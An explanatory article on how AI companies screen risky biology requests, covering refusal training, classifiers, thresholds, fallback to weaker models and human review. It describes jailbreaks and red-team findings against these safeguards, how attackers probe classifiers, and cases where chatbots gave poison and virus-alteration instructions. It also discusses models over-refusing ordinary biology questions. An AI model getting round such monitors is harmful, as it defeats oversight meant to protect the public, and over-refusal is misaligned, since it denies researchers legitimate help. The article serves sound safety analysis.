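# Refusal and staged human review of AI answers to risky biology requests

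## Why some biology requests are hard to answer safely

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can answer detailed questions about biology. Most of these questions carry no risk, such as when a patient asks about a blood test or a student asks how cells divide. A few are plain requests for help with a weapon. Dual-use requests fall between these, because their answers could serve legitimate research or help someone cause harm. The company that runs the model can let it answer, train it to decline, block the answer with separate software, send the request to a weaker model, or refer it to a human reviewer. Each choice can harm either scientists, who lose a useful tool, or the public, if a dangerous answer gets through.

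### One question, two askers

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example question "What features of viral surface proteins are recognized by human antibodies?" Antibodies are proteins that the immune system makes against an infection, and they attach to particular spots on the outside of a virus. A vaccine researcher needs to know those spots because a vaccine has to get the body to attack them. A malicious user could want the same facts to think about how a virus might escape antibodies. Both would type the same words, and the same answer would be correct for both, so the text doesn't show who is asking or what they intend.

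Beneficial biology research often involves dangerous pathogens or toxins. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a post by Claude's developer, Anthropic, gives two examples. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the developers of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, started from toxic components of snake venom. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious use of Google DeepMind's models, said in The Irish Times' *One screw-up ... and we will destroy any remaining trust* that the information behind a bioweapon is also the information behind an antidote or a vaccine.

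A company could ask users why they want the information, and current models do take such explanations into account. But as Wybitul notes, the explanations come from the user's own messages, and a user can make them up. An adversary can also replace an alarming question with a series of ordinary ones, each about as innocent as the one about antibodies. Reading the text more closely helps with requests that are plainly harmless or plainly harmful, but much less with those in between.

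A system that has only the text must treat the vaccine researcher and the malicious user alike, so it gets one of them wrong. Stopping the researcher's harmless request is a false positive, and answering the malicious user's harmful one is a false negative. Suppose 10,000 people send the antibody question and one of them means harm. Answering everyone produces one false negative, while refusing everyone produces 9,999 false positives. No change in the system's strictness brings both numbers to zero, because the 10,000 messages are the same. Which policy is better depends on how much the answer would add to the malicious user's ability to do damage, and on what the other 9,999 people would lose if refused.

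Companies do not always count errors this way. Anthropic describes a false positive as its software reacting to content outside the scope the company set. For Fable 5, one of its leading models of 2026, that scope includes dual-use subjects such as virology, so stopping the vaccine researcher's question would probably not count as an error, even though the researcher loses an answer to a harmless question. Anyone comparing published error rates has to check which of the two definitions each company used.

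### How a request becomes an answer

A hosted model runs on computers that its company controls, so the company can intervene before the model writes an answer, while it writes, and after it finishes. It can also act on the user's account. When the user types a question into an app, the company's software sends it to the model along with the conversation so far and the company's standing instructions. The model writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time, and each new piece depends on the request and on everything already written. The software usually shows these pieces to the user as they come.

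Developers apply the earliest safeguards before anyone asks a question. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a survey of safeguards by an industry body of AI developers, includes removing hazardous material from a model's training text. This is hard to do cleanly because the same knowledge of pathogens supports vaccine work, and a model can sometimes infer what its developer left out. Developers also train models on examples of requests they should decline, and reward them for answers that human raters prefer. This training produces refusal, in which the model itself declines to answer, or declines only the risky part. Refusal training changes the model's behaviour but leaves most of its knowledge in place, so an adversarial request (a "jailbreak") can sometimes draw that knowledge out.

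A classifier is a separate automated system, often a smaller AI model, that judges a request or an answer and can stop the answer. It can check the request before the model starts writing. It can also check the answer as the model writes it and cut it off partway, which catches cases where a harmless-looking question leads to a dangerous reply. These checks add delay, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that they can block many legitimate scientific queries. They can also miss a harmful project that someone has split into many small questions or spread across several accounts.

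After the model finishes an answer, the company can still withhold it, unless the user has already watched it appear on the screen. Wybitul suggests an additional safety review at this point for borderline cases, where the classifier's confidence is low. Once the user has read the answer, the company can only keep a record and watch what the user does next.

A single question about antibodies reveals little, so it may take months of questions from one account to show a project taking shape. In September 2026, Anthropic said that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). *AI让生物武器更易研发*, a report in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, puts the number of cases at five, all involving researchers outside the United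 States whose accounts Anthropic banned. Holding a real research post evidently did not settle what a researcher's work was for. Monitoring accounts for suspicious patterns is also difficult, since harmful and ordinary research can look much alike, and a company that does it may flag honest scientists or intrude on their privacy.

A person's account can also allow them to get answers that others don't. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model available only to organisations it approves. It has the same weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model works) as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of one set of questions about biological risk, while Astra refused 29.2%. A scientist at an approved laboratory and a member of the public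 may therefore get different responses to the antibody question from models with the same weights.

All these controls work only if the company runs the model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it without a classifier, and the developer has no account to suspend. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the US think tank RAND, described her team's tests of such models in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026). The team found the models' capabilities quite comparable to those of frontier models, and their safeguards trivial and cheap to remove. A safeguard on a hosted model therefore withholds from a capable adversary only the help that an open-weight model would not provide.

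### How much an answer could help

The harm from a false negative depends on uplift, which is how much better a person performs a task with an AI model than with other resources, such as the internet. A fact in every textbook provides no uplift. Even a useful answer is a small part of what an attacker needs. RAND's Guerra points out that the person would still have to obtain materials, make something that works and then use it, and would face technical and practical barriers at each step.

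Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, measured uplift in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI tools and 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that ran without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They had an equipped laboratory and materials, but no protocols or teacher.

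The main measure was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. Experts had predicted 27% and experienced forecasters 12%. Because so few people finished, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

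The researchers later pooled all five of the trial's tasks, the core three and two others, in one statistical model. They estimated that participants were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task with AI help (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with a slight hindrance, no effect, or more than a doubling of the chance of success. This analysis also deserves less trust than one fixed beforehand, because it was chosen after the results were in. Participants with AI models did tend to get further through the individual steps, even when they did not finish.

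One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, called the result a snapshot of mid-2025. The trial directly covers one threat, a novice attempting laboratory work they could not otherwise do. Nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate real-world effects.

All the models in the trial predate 2026, and there is some reason to expect a different result from newer ones. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. In the DNA task, 60 people in the AI group had requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. The notebooks showed that only 29 used the right materials with the right method in their final attempt. Twelve people succeeded, so the success rate among those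 with a workable plan may have been as high as 41%. Bad advice from the models may explain some of the failures that had looked like a lack of manual skill, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI models had already outperformed novices with the internet alone on tasks done wholly at a computer.

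In a post on 7 August 2026, Anthropic wrote that its model Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift, meaning capabilities that the person could not find anywhere else. This is the company's own assessment, and it gave no figure for the uplift. The claim probably refers to the model without its safeguards. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5 and another release, Mythos 5, are the same underlying model, and it wrote in the accompanying safety document that "the unsafeguarded Mythos 5" could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors.

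The trial and the company's statement are compatible because Hong and colleagues tested beginners with older models, while Anthropic was judging a newer model, partly with far better equipped people in mind. Neither establishes how likely an attack is. Guerra told The Irish Times that nobody can test biology end to end, because that would mean testing a person actually building a bioweapon. The Stanford microbiologist David Relman said that scientists had not reached consensus on the level of risk. A company setting its policy for the antibody question is weighing the frequent, visible harm of turning researchers away against a rare harm whose size it cannot measure.

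### The possible responses

A company has more to choose from than an answer and a refusal. The possible responses run roughly from the mildest to the most severe:

- A full answer.
- A full answer, with closer logging of what the account does.
- A partial answer, in which the model gives general background and declines the risky detail.
- A fallback: the system sends the stopped request to a less capable model, which answers instead.
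- A held answer: the system suspends the answer until a reviewer decides whether to release it.
- A message that tells the user which proof of identity or qualification would unlock the answer.
- A refusal by the model, or a stop by a classifier, with no answer from any model.
- Deliberately slow or poor answers without notice to the user, an experimental idea that the Frontier Model Forum lists with the warning that it could severely mislead legitimate users.
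- Restriction or suspension of the account.

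## How a risky request is detected and its answer stopped

If someone types the antibody question into a chatbot, the model may refuse, or a classifier may stop the answer before the user reads it. Companies use both so that if a user gets the model to write a dangerous answer, the classifier can still stop it.

### Refusal by the model

A developer has to decide which answers a model should withhold before training it to refuse. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives the company's rules for biology and test results for each layer of protection. It is the safety document for ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot released in July 2025 that could browse the web and run programs. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so the results are dated, but they help show how the layers work together.

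OpenAI and outside specialists in biosecurity and virology began by listing the steps that a person would have to complete to cause harm with a known respiratory virus. They marked the steps where failure would stop or badly delay the person and where AI could help most. OpenAI then sorted biological content into categories, of which it considers three the most important:

- **Biological weaponization:** help with weapons work that is unlikely to have any legitimate use.
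- **High-risk dual-use biology:** help that would make someone meaningfully better at designing, modifying, growing, stabilising or deploying a biological agent that copies itself. Vaccine and drug research can require the same help.
- **Low-risk dual-use biology:** general explanations that would not directly equip anyone to run experiments or obtain materials.

OpenAI trained the model to refuse all requests for weaponization help, and never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics. A member of the public can still get high-level insight into a dual-use subject. The antibody question probably counts as low-risk, so the model could explain what antibodies recognise on a virus, much as an immunology textbook does. If the user then asked how to change a particular virus so that antibodies no longer recognised it, the model should withhold the detail, whether the user was designing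 a vaccine or a weapon. The rules depend more on how much an answer would help someone do the work than on its subject.

OpenAI tested this training on two sets of difficult requests, counting either a refusal or a suitably general answer as safe. The harder set came from experienced testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety, who had tried to draw out information that the model was supposed to withhold. Before any other safeguard acted, the model responded safely to 87.9% of these requests, compared with 77.9% for o4-mini, an earlier model. On the other set, which resembled the riskiest part of ordinary traffic, it responded safely 96.9% of the time, compared with 90.5% for o4-mini.

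More training narrows this gap, but the same model still judges the request and answers it, and most of what it knows about the situation comes from text the user wrote. A misleading enough story can therefore distort both the judgement and the answer. This is a reason to add a separate classifier, which has a narrower job because it does not have to be helpful to the user or follow the user's instructions. The developer can also retrain the classifier without changing the main model.

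### From written rules to a classifier

Developers train classifiers to detect risky requests, using examples that they can produce from written rules. A simple filter that searched for the names of dangerous viruses would block many questions about vaccine research and miss dangerous questions that named no virus.

Anthropic trains what it calls constitutional classifiers using a constitution, a set of rules in ordinary language for which content the classifier should stop and which it should let through. A language model can write many sample requests and answers for each rule, including some in other languages and some that imitate known jailbreaks. Each sample gets a label based on the rule, and the classifier learns from the labelled samples to sort new messages.

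For example, one rule might allow general explanations of how the immune system recognises viruses, and another might stop help with altering a virus to avoid that recognition. The antibody question would appear among the allowed samples in many different wordings. The most useful samples are close to the boundary between allowed and stopped requests, such as two questions that share most of their vocabulary, where one asks for an explanation and the other for a design. If the rules omit a legitimate activity, the samples will probably omit it too, and the classifier may stop it. Adding the activity to the rules, producing new samples and retraining the classifier can correct this.

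A classifier can check a conversation at several points. OpenAI's system for ChatGPT agent checked the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer. OpenAI acknowledged that a user might still briefly see prohibited information in a summary of the model's reasoning or in the record of its actions before the system blocked the final answer. The company thought these fragments were unlikely to contain enough detail to be harmful.

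On Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1, the checks cover everything the model reads. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* lists stored memories, files, web search results and material from connected services. If a vaccine researcher attaches a virology manuscript and asks only about grammar, the manuscript could therefore trigger a block.

### Where to set the threshold

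A classifier typically gives each message a score, which is roughly the estimated likelihood that the message contains content the rules say to stop. The developer chooses a threshold, and the system stops every message that scores above it. A lower threshold stops more harmful requests but also more harmless ones.

Recall is the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches, so the false-negative rate is one minus the recall. Precision is the share of stopped requests that are harmful. When harmful requests are rare, even an accurate classifier mostly stops harmless ones. Suppose people send 100,000 biology questions, ten of them harmful, and a classifier catches nine of the ten and wrongly stops 1% of the rest. Its recall is 90%, but it has stopped about 1,000 harmless questions, so its precision is below 1%. If catching the tenth required a threshold that stopped 5% of harmless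 questions, about 4,000 more would go unanswered.

Precision is hard to compare between tests because it depends on the share of requests that are harmful. A classifier will have much higher precision on a test set in which half the requests are harmful than on real traffic, even if it is equally good at identifying harmful requests in both.

Anthropic deliberately accepts some of these errors. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained the company's thresholds for cybersecurity, and Anthropic later described its biology classifiers in the same way. Requests range from clearly benign, through probably benign and dual-use, to clearly harmful. Anthropic wants to stop the dual-use and harmful requests. It also stops many of the probably benign ones as what it calls a safety margin, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

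The margin allows for ordinary classifier mistakes and for weak jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks get the user only slightly past the point where the classifier would normally stop them, and if the margin is wide, the answer they get is probably harmless. Anthropic considers a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, much more serious.

In June 2026, after researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The company said the classifier would also stop harmless requests more often during routine programming. Tightening a biology classifier involves the same trade-off, but the people who lose answers are doctors, students and scientists.

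### A quick check followed by a slower one

OpenAI used two classifiers in sequence for ChatGPT agent. A fast one checked all the traffic, but only for whether the content was about biology. If it was, a slower model that reasons before reaching a conclusion (the "reasoning monitor") classified the content under OpenAI's rules, and the category determined whether the user could see it.

This division saves time and computing power. On a sample meant to represent ordinary traffic, the fast classifier had a recall of 96.0% and a precision of 73.7%. Suppose that 5% of a million messages concern biology and that these rates hold. The fast classifier would pass on about 65,000 messages, of which 48,000 would be about biology. The reasoning monitor would read those 65,000 and skip the other 935,000. The fast classifier's false positives do little harm, because a recipe or a legal question that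 reaches the reasoning monitor by mistake will probably pass. Its false negatives matter more, because the 2,000 biology messages it missed in this example would never reach the reasoning monitor. OpenAI therefore chose a threshold that would catch at least 95% of biology content and accepted lower precision.

The slower model's task is harder because the antibody question and a request to help a virus escape antibodies are both about biology. A model that can reason is better able to assess what an answer would let someone do. OpenAI tested its reasoning monitor on a deliberately difficult set of requests and answers that biology experts had labelled by hand. Some were borderline cases, and others were jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version of the monitor. The monitor's recall was 83.8%, so it missed about one in six of the cases it should have caught. Its precision was 64.7%, so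 about one in three of its alarms was false.

In April 2025, OpenAI reported that 98.7% of risky biology conversations were blocked in a test of o3 and o4-mini. The later figure of 83.8% comes from newer models and a different test, which OpenAI built partly from cases that had already defeated the monitor, so the drop does not show that the safeguards got worse.

On hard requests, the model failed to refuse 12.1% of the time and the monitor missed 16.2%. If these failures were independent, both would happen about 2% of the time (0.121 × 0.162 ≈ 0.02). The true figure is probably higher for a skilled adversary, because a story that misleads the model may also mislead the monitor. The two rates also come from different test sets, so 2% is only an illustration.

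If 2% of attempts succeeded, a user who made 50 independent attempts would have about a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>). But one success would not be enough for an attack. OpenAI expected that a malicious user would have to question the model persistently for weeks or months. It therefore put most of its effort into preventing universal jailbreaks, which would give that user a reliable way past the safeguards. It also looked for accounts that kept making risky requests, so it could review and ban them.

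Before the release, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found seven universal jailbreaks that worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI says it fixed all seven. The institute had an advantage over most attackers because OpenAI let it read the policy text and the monitor's reasoning. In a separate exercise, 16 testers with relevant doctorates made 179 submissions, and 16 of the submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. In each case, OpenAI either fixed the weakness or decided its rules allowed the content. In 25 other submissions, the testers complained that the model had been too cautious about safe biology.

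FAR.AI, a research organisation, tested ChatGPT agent for 40 hours and found three weaknesses that let attacks past some of the layers of safeguards but not all. It warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and use of tools, so a failure in that monitoring could undermine much of the system. FAR.AI still preferred this approach to checking only the final answer, because the reasoning can reveal what the model is trying to do. Overall, it judged that ChatGPT agent resisted biological jailbreaks better than the comparable models it had tested.

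### What the user gets instead

When a safeguard blocks a full answer, the simplest response the company can give instead is a refusal with no further help. This withholds help from a malicious user, but also from a vaccine researcher, who may then ask another company's model or an open-weight one.

A less detailed answer is often more useful. The researcher who asks about antibodies gets an explanation from the company's best model, without practical instructions. The main model has to write this kind of answer itself, since a classifier can only let text through or stop it. However, a patient user may collect many general answers and assemble them into something more specific. OpenAI thought this risk was low, based on a test with people trained in science or engineering but not in biology. They took hour-long quizzes about producing two dangerous biological agents. On one quiz, people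 who used the model scored 50.5% on average and people without it scored 44.7%. On the other, the scores were 36.9% and 37.8%. OpenAI designed the test to detect only a large effect, so it could have missed a modest benefit. An hour is also much shorter than the weeks or months that OpenAI expected a real attempt to take.

Companies that build software on Fable 5 connect to it through an API, an interface between programs. If a request is blocked and the company has not set up a fallback in advance, Anthropic returns a response that gives a reason for stopping, and the company's software has to handle it. In Anthropic's own apps, users can turn off automatic fallback. A blocked request then pauses the conversation until the user edits the message or sends it to a weaker model. Either interruption is most disruptive when the model is halfway through a long task.

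Anthropic also charges for biology requests that its classifiers stop before the model has written anything, though not for cybersecurity requests stopped at that stage. It says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, since an attacker who probes a classifier with thousands of messages has to pay for them, but honest researchers also pay when the classifier stops their questions by mistake.

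With fallback, the user still gets a complete answer. If a classifier stops the antibody question on Fable 5, the system sends the same request to a model from Anthropic's less capable Opus series and labels the answer with that model's name. The conversation then stays with the Opus model until the user switches back. The switch back may not last, because the original question is still in the conversation and can trigger the classifier again.

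A fallback is safe only if the weaker model adds little to what a malicious user could find elsewhere or has adequate safeguards of its own. Opus models have their own classifiers, which can block the request a second time. The weaker model also changes over time. In June 2026, Fable 5 sent biology requests to Opus 4.8, and by August it sent them to the newer Opus 5. Such an upgrade gives a better answer to the vaccine researcher and possibly to the malicious user as well.

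### Fable 5 and the cost of a wide margin

Fable 5 is a useful test of these choices because Anthropic started with an extremely strict classifier and then publicly loosened it. Earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it said it was no longer certain this was enough. It was concerned that well-resourced groups might seek help with very risky research, and the new model was better at real scientific tasks.

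Anthropic gave an example from gene therapy, which uses harmless viruses to carry genes into a patient's cells. It tested whether its models could predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of such a virus's outer shell. The underlying model did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained it for the task. This ability could help someone improve a gene therapy or design a dangerous virus, and a narrow list of weapons topics would not cover requests that use it.

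Anthropic therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, knowing that this would stop many harmless questions. The company said the alternative was to delay the model's release for weeks or months while it improved the classifier, which would have made programmers, lawyers and other users with no interest in biology wait.

At launch, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. That average covers every subject, and most people were not asking about biology, so it is a poor guide to how often a biologist would be blocked. According to Anthropic, a biologist would almost always be blocked.

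Users soon found that very basic questions triggered the safeguards. For *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026), a Business Insider reporter asked how misinformation about cancer spreads online and requested an explanation of some types of cancer. Claude switched to Opus 4.8. According to the on-screen notice, the safeguards covered most biology topics and "may flag safe, normal content as well." The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reported that the excessive blocking became a running joke, and one observer said Fable 5 still would not explain how babies are made. Users also reported that harmless requests had stopped some sessions mid-task.

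Anthropic announced a new biology classifier in a post dated 7 August. Over several weeks, its staff had rewritten the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, using comments from experts inside and outside the company. They produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research content. In Anthropic's own tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. The company expected the change to help students, healthcare workers doing clinical tasks, and people who wanted to understand symptoms or laboratory results.

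Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The antibody question is close to this boundary because it reads like a course question, which the new rules were meant to allow, but also concerns virology. The classifier might allow it when a student asks it on its own but stop it in a long conversation about a particular virus.

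A company can reduce the number of requests its classifier stops by teaching it to distinguish better between harmless and risky requests, raising the threshold for blocking, or deciding that some topics no longer need blocking. The 85% figure doesn't show how much each of these contributed. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* gives an example from cybersecurity, where false positives fell by 60% partly because the company had decided to let the new model look for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says that its biology classifier did become better at subtle distinctions. To confirm this, an outsider would need the false-negative rate before and after the update, measured on the same set of harmful requests. If that rate stayed the same while fallbacks fell by 85%, the classifier improved, but if it rose, the update made the system more convenient partly by making it less safe.

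The August announcement gives no false-negative rate. Anthropic may have reason to keep a breakdown by topic private, since it could show an attacker where the classifier is weakest. A single overall rate would reveal much less, and OpenAI published one for ChatGPT agent. The public has good evidence that Fable 5 now blocks fewer harmless requests, but without an overall rate it has only Anthropic's word that the model remained as safe.

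Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) bases this decision on the company's judgment that the model could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon (CB-1). The company also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one (CB-2). On its help page, Anthropic wrote that biology was among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. Those rates use Anthropic's own definition of a false positive, which excludes blocked questions on subjects it means to block, such as virology.

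Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos again share one underlying model, and Fable is the version with strong enough safeguards for general release. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and about 40% fewer in biology. If the August and November figures could be combined, 1,000 biology fallbacks at launch would have fallen to 150 in August and 90 in November, but this is only a rough indication because the measurements may cover different users and products. Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks and sends them to Opus 5.

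Anthropic says that the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as those on Fable 5.1, but the report by Help Net Security includes no false-negative rate to support this. The underlying model has become more capable, so each harmful request that gets through could do more damage. Anthropic again decided that the model had not reached CB-2. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with that decision but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what test result would have changed it. Similarly, Anthropic has described the direction in which it moved the classifier's boundary, but not how many missed requests would make it move the boundary back.

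### Should users know that a weaker model answered?

Anthropic has told users about biology fallbacks since the launch of Fable 5. But Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reported that the model initially downgraded some requests about developing advanced AI systems without telling users, and that the only disclosure was in a 319-page safety document. AI researchers objected. The day after the launch, Anthropic said it would make these fallbacks visible and give API customers a reason for each one. It apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic also amended the safety document, which now describes a fallback to an Opus model.

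A malicious user who sees a notice learns that the message was flagged and can reword it until the notices stop. A hidden fallback makes this probing harder, though perhaps not much harder, because a determined user can compare the quality of several answers and guess which model wrote them. Companies can also respond to probing in other ways, such as by charging for blocked requests or watching for accounts that trigger many of them.

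A vaccine researcher who mistakes an Opus 5 answer for one from Fable 5, the stronger model, may trust it more than it deserves. If the answer is poor, the researcher may conclude that Fable 5 cannot do the task. Anyone comparing models for a publication would record the wrong one. The researcher also has no reason to rephrase an ambiguous question, report a mistake or apply for a more permissive version, because nothing appears to have gone wrong.

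The case for telling users is therefore stronger in biology, as long as the notice doesn't reveal too much. Anthropic's notice for Fable 5 lists the broad subjects that the safeguards cover, and the label on the answer shows which model wrote it. The researcher doesn't need to know which words raised the classifier's score, and those words would be the most useful information for someone trying to get around the classifier.

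## How flagged requests are reviewed by software and people

After a classifier stops an answer, the company has to decide what to do about the person who asked. A vaccine researcher who triggers the classifier once probably needs no further attention, while an account that returns to the same dangerous subject for weeks probably does. Software sorts most of these cases, and people examine the few that remain.

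### What happens after a block

According to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), the company's system blocks an answer that looks unsafe, which triggers an automated review. A person reviews the case "when needed", but the company did not explain what makes human review necessary. If OpenAI finds misuse, it can suspend the account, investigate the user further and, in egregious cases, notify the police.

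Each stage can use more information than the one before. The classifier checks the current conversation and determines only whether the user may read the answer. Automated review can compare that conversation with earlier ones and determine whether a person should review the pattern. *Covered Models*, an Anthropic help page about its most capable models, says the company runs automated systems over stored conversations for this reason.

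A human investigator can also look at information outside the conversation, such as where the user seems to work, how they opened the account and which other accounts share its internet connection. The investigator then decides whether the user has probably broken the rules. The antibody question might look more suspicious if it were the fiftieth in a series about one virus, or if it came from an account linked to others the company had already banned.

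This kind of review suits biology. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, an article for the non-profit NTI, Teran points out that developing a weapon would probably require weeks or months of questions, which gives the company time to notice and step in.

Many people use OpenAI's models through other companies' software, so OpenAI has separate rules for those companies. OpenAI sorts their requests by risk. If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to the model.

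One user could cause everyone else in an organisation to lose access. To avoid this, OpenAI recommends that developers label each request with a "safety identifier", a code that stands for one user without revealing who it is. When OpenAI is highly confident that a user has violated its policies, it can block only that user's identifier. It says it cannot currently unblock an identifier, so a virologist blocked by mistake would have no simple way to regain access. OpenAI also asks developers to prevent blocked users from opening new accounts.

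A rule that counts repeated high-risk requests will tend to affect honest virologists more than most people, because they ask such questions every day for work. OpenAI refers these researchers to its vetted access programme for the life sciences.

These steps are mostly for judging the user, after the system has blocked the answer. If a reviewer concludes that the vaccine researcher did nothing wrong, the researcher keeps the account but still has no answer. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes a step in which an employee reads a blocked biology answer and releases it.

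If a user may be violating its policies, OpenAI can delay the start of an answer while it runs additional automated checks. The user then sees either the full answer or nothing. OpenAI also pauses some conversations with its Astra models when an agent may have misunderstood its instructions, for example while transferring sensitive data. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* explains that the user can read the findings and may be able to let the agent continue. These pauses address mistakes by the agent rather than risky biology, and no company reviewer makes the decision.

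### Why people see only a few of the flags

Human review is slow, and almost all flags are false when harmful requests are rare. In an invented example, a company receives 1,000,000 biology requests a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its classifier flags 95% of the harmful requests and 0.5% of the rest. A second automated stage examines the flagged requests and keeps 90% of the harmful ones and 2% of the harmless ones. If a person needs 15 minutes for each case, the second stage cuts human review from about 1,250 hours a day to about 27.

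| Requests remaining | Harmful | Harmless | Total | Hours for people to review them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 | 250,000 |
| After the classifier | 9.5 | about 5,000 | about 5,010 | about 1,250 |
| After the second stage | about 8.6 | about 100 | about 109 | about 27 |

If each reviewer can spend six hours a day on cases, the company needs about 210 reviewers on duty without the second stage and five with it. The second stage also raises the proportion of reviewed cases that are harmful from about one in 530 to about one in 13. Without it, a reviewer could work for weeks before seeing a harmful case.

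The second stage also discards some harmful requests. Over 100 days, users would send this company 1,000 harmful requests. The classifier would miss 50, and users would get dangerous answers to those. The second stage would discard another 95, whose answers would stay blocked, but nobody would examine the accounts that sent them. Human reviewers would see the remaining 855. If the second stage could also release answers, the 95 discarded requests would become false negatives too.

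The company could make the second stage stricter. If it passed on only 1% of the harmless flags and 80% of the harmful ones, human review would take about 14 hours a day instead of 27, but the number of harmful cases discarded in 100 days would rise from 95 to 190. The 90% in the original example may already be optimistic for difficult requests, since OpenAI's reasoning monitor for ChatGPT agent caught 83.8% of the violations in its hardest test.

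A user who keeps sending harmful requests gives the company more chances to notice. In the example, each harmful request has an 85.5% chance of reaching a person. If the chances were independent, a user who sent three would escape notice about 0.3% of the time (0.145<sup>3</sup>). The real chance of escaping notice is probably higher, since the same cover story may work each time.

Fifteen minutes is also too short for the hardest cases. A reviewer may be able to clear a student's question about antibodies faster, but one researcher Anthropic investigated had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude. If ten of the 109 cases each took eight hours, the total would rise from 27 hours to about 105. The company would also need people who understand virology well enough to judge these cases.

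### The accounts OpenAI suspended

On 25 July 2026, the Wall Street Journal published an investigation into people who had asked ChatGPT for help with biological weapons and poisons. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) reported that there were hundreds of these people and that the requests had surged after OpenAI upgraded the chatbot in the summer of 2025. OpenAI banned accounts but did not tell the police.

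In some of these cases, the safeguards failed before any review, so OpenAI could remove the users only after they had received answers. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, some users received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. Executives had reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, because this would block health researchers.

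Mediafax's *ChatGPT a oferit instrucțiuni despre crearea armelor biologice*, a Romanian account of the investigation, describes two of the exchanges. One user wanted to alter a virus so that the existing vaccine would not stop an outbreak. Another asked how to make a highly toxic poison and mentioned killing their parents. ChatGPT gave instructions in both cases. People familiar with such exchanges said it was unclear whether users were really trying to make weapons or testing what chatbots would do. Users had also sent similar requests to Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok.

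OpenAI says it reports a conversation to the police when it identifies an "imminent and credible" risk of harm, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*. Gizmodo reported that, by OpenAI's account, a human reviewer makes that judgement when a user seems to be planning to hurt others. US law does not generally require AI companies to report such requests, so each company sets its own threshold.

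A test of imminence makes sense for someone who describes an attack planned for tomorrow. It is less suited to biological weapons, because a person who needs months to produce one poses no imminent threat for most of that time. By the time the threat is imminent, the person may no longer need the chatbot. A threshold based on how serious and specific the requests are would probably catch more of these projects early.

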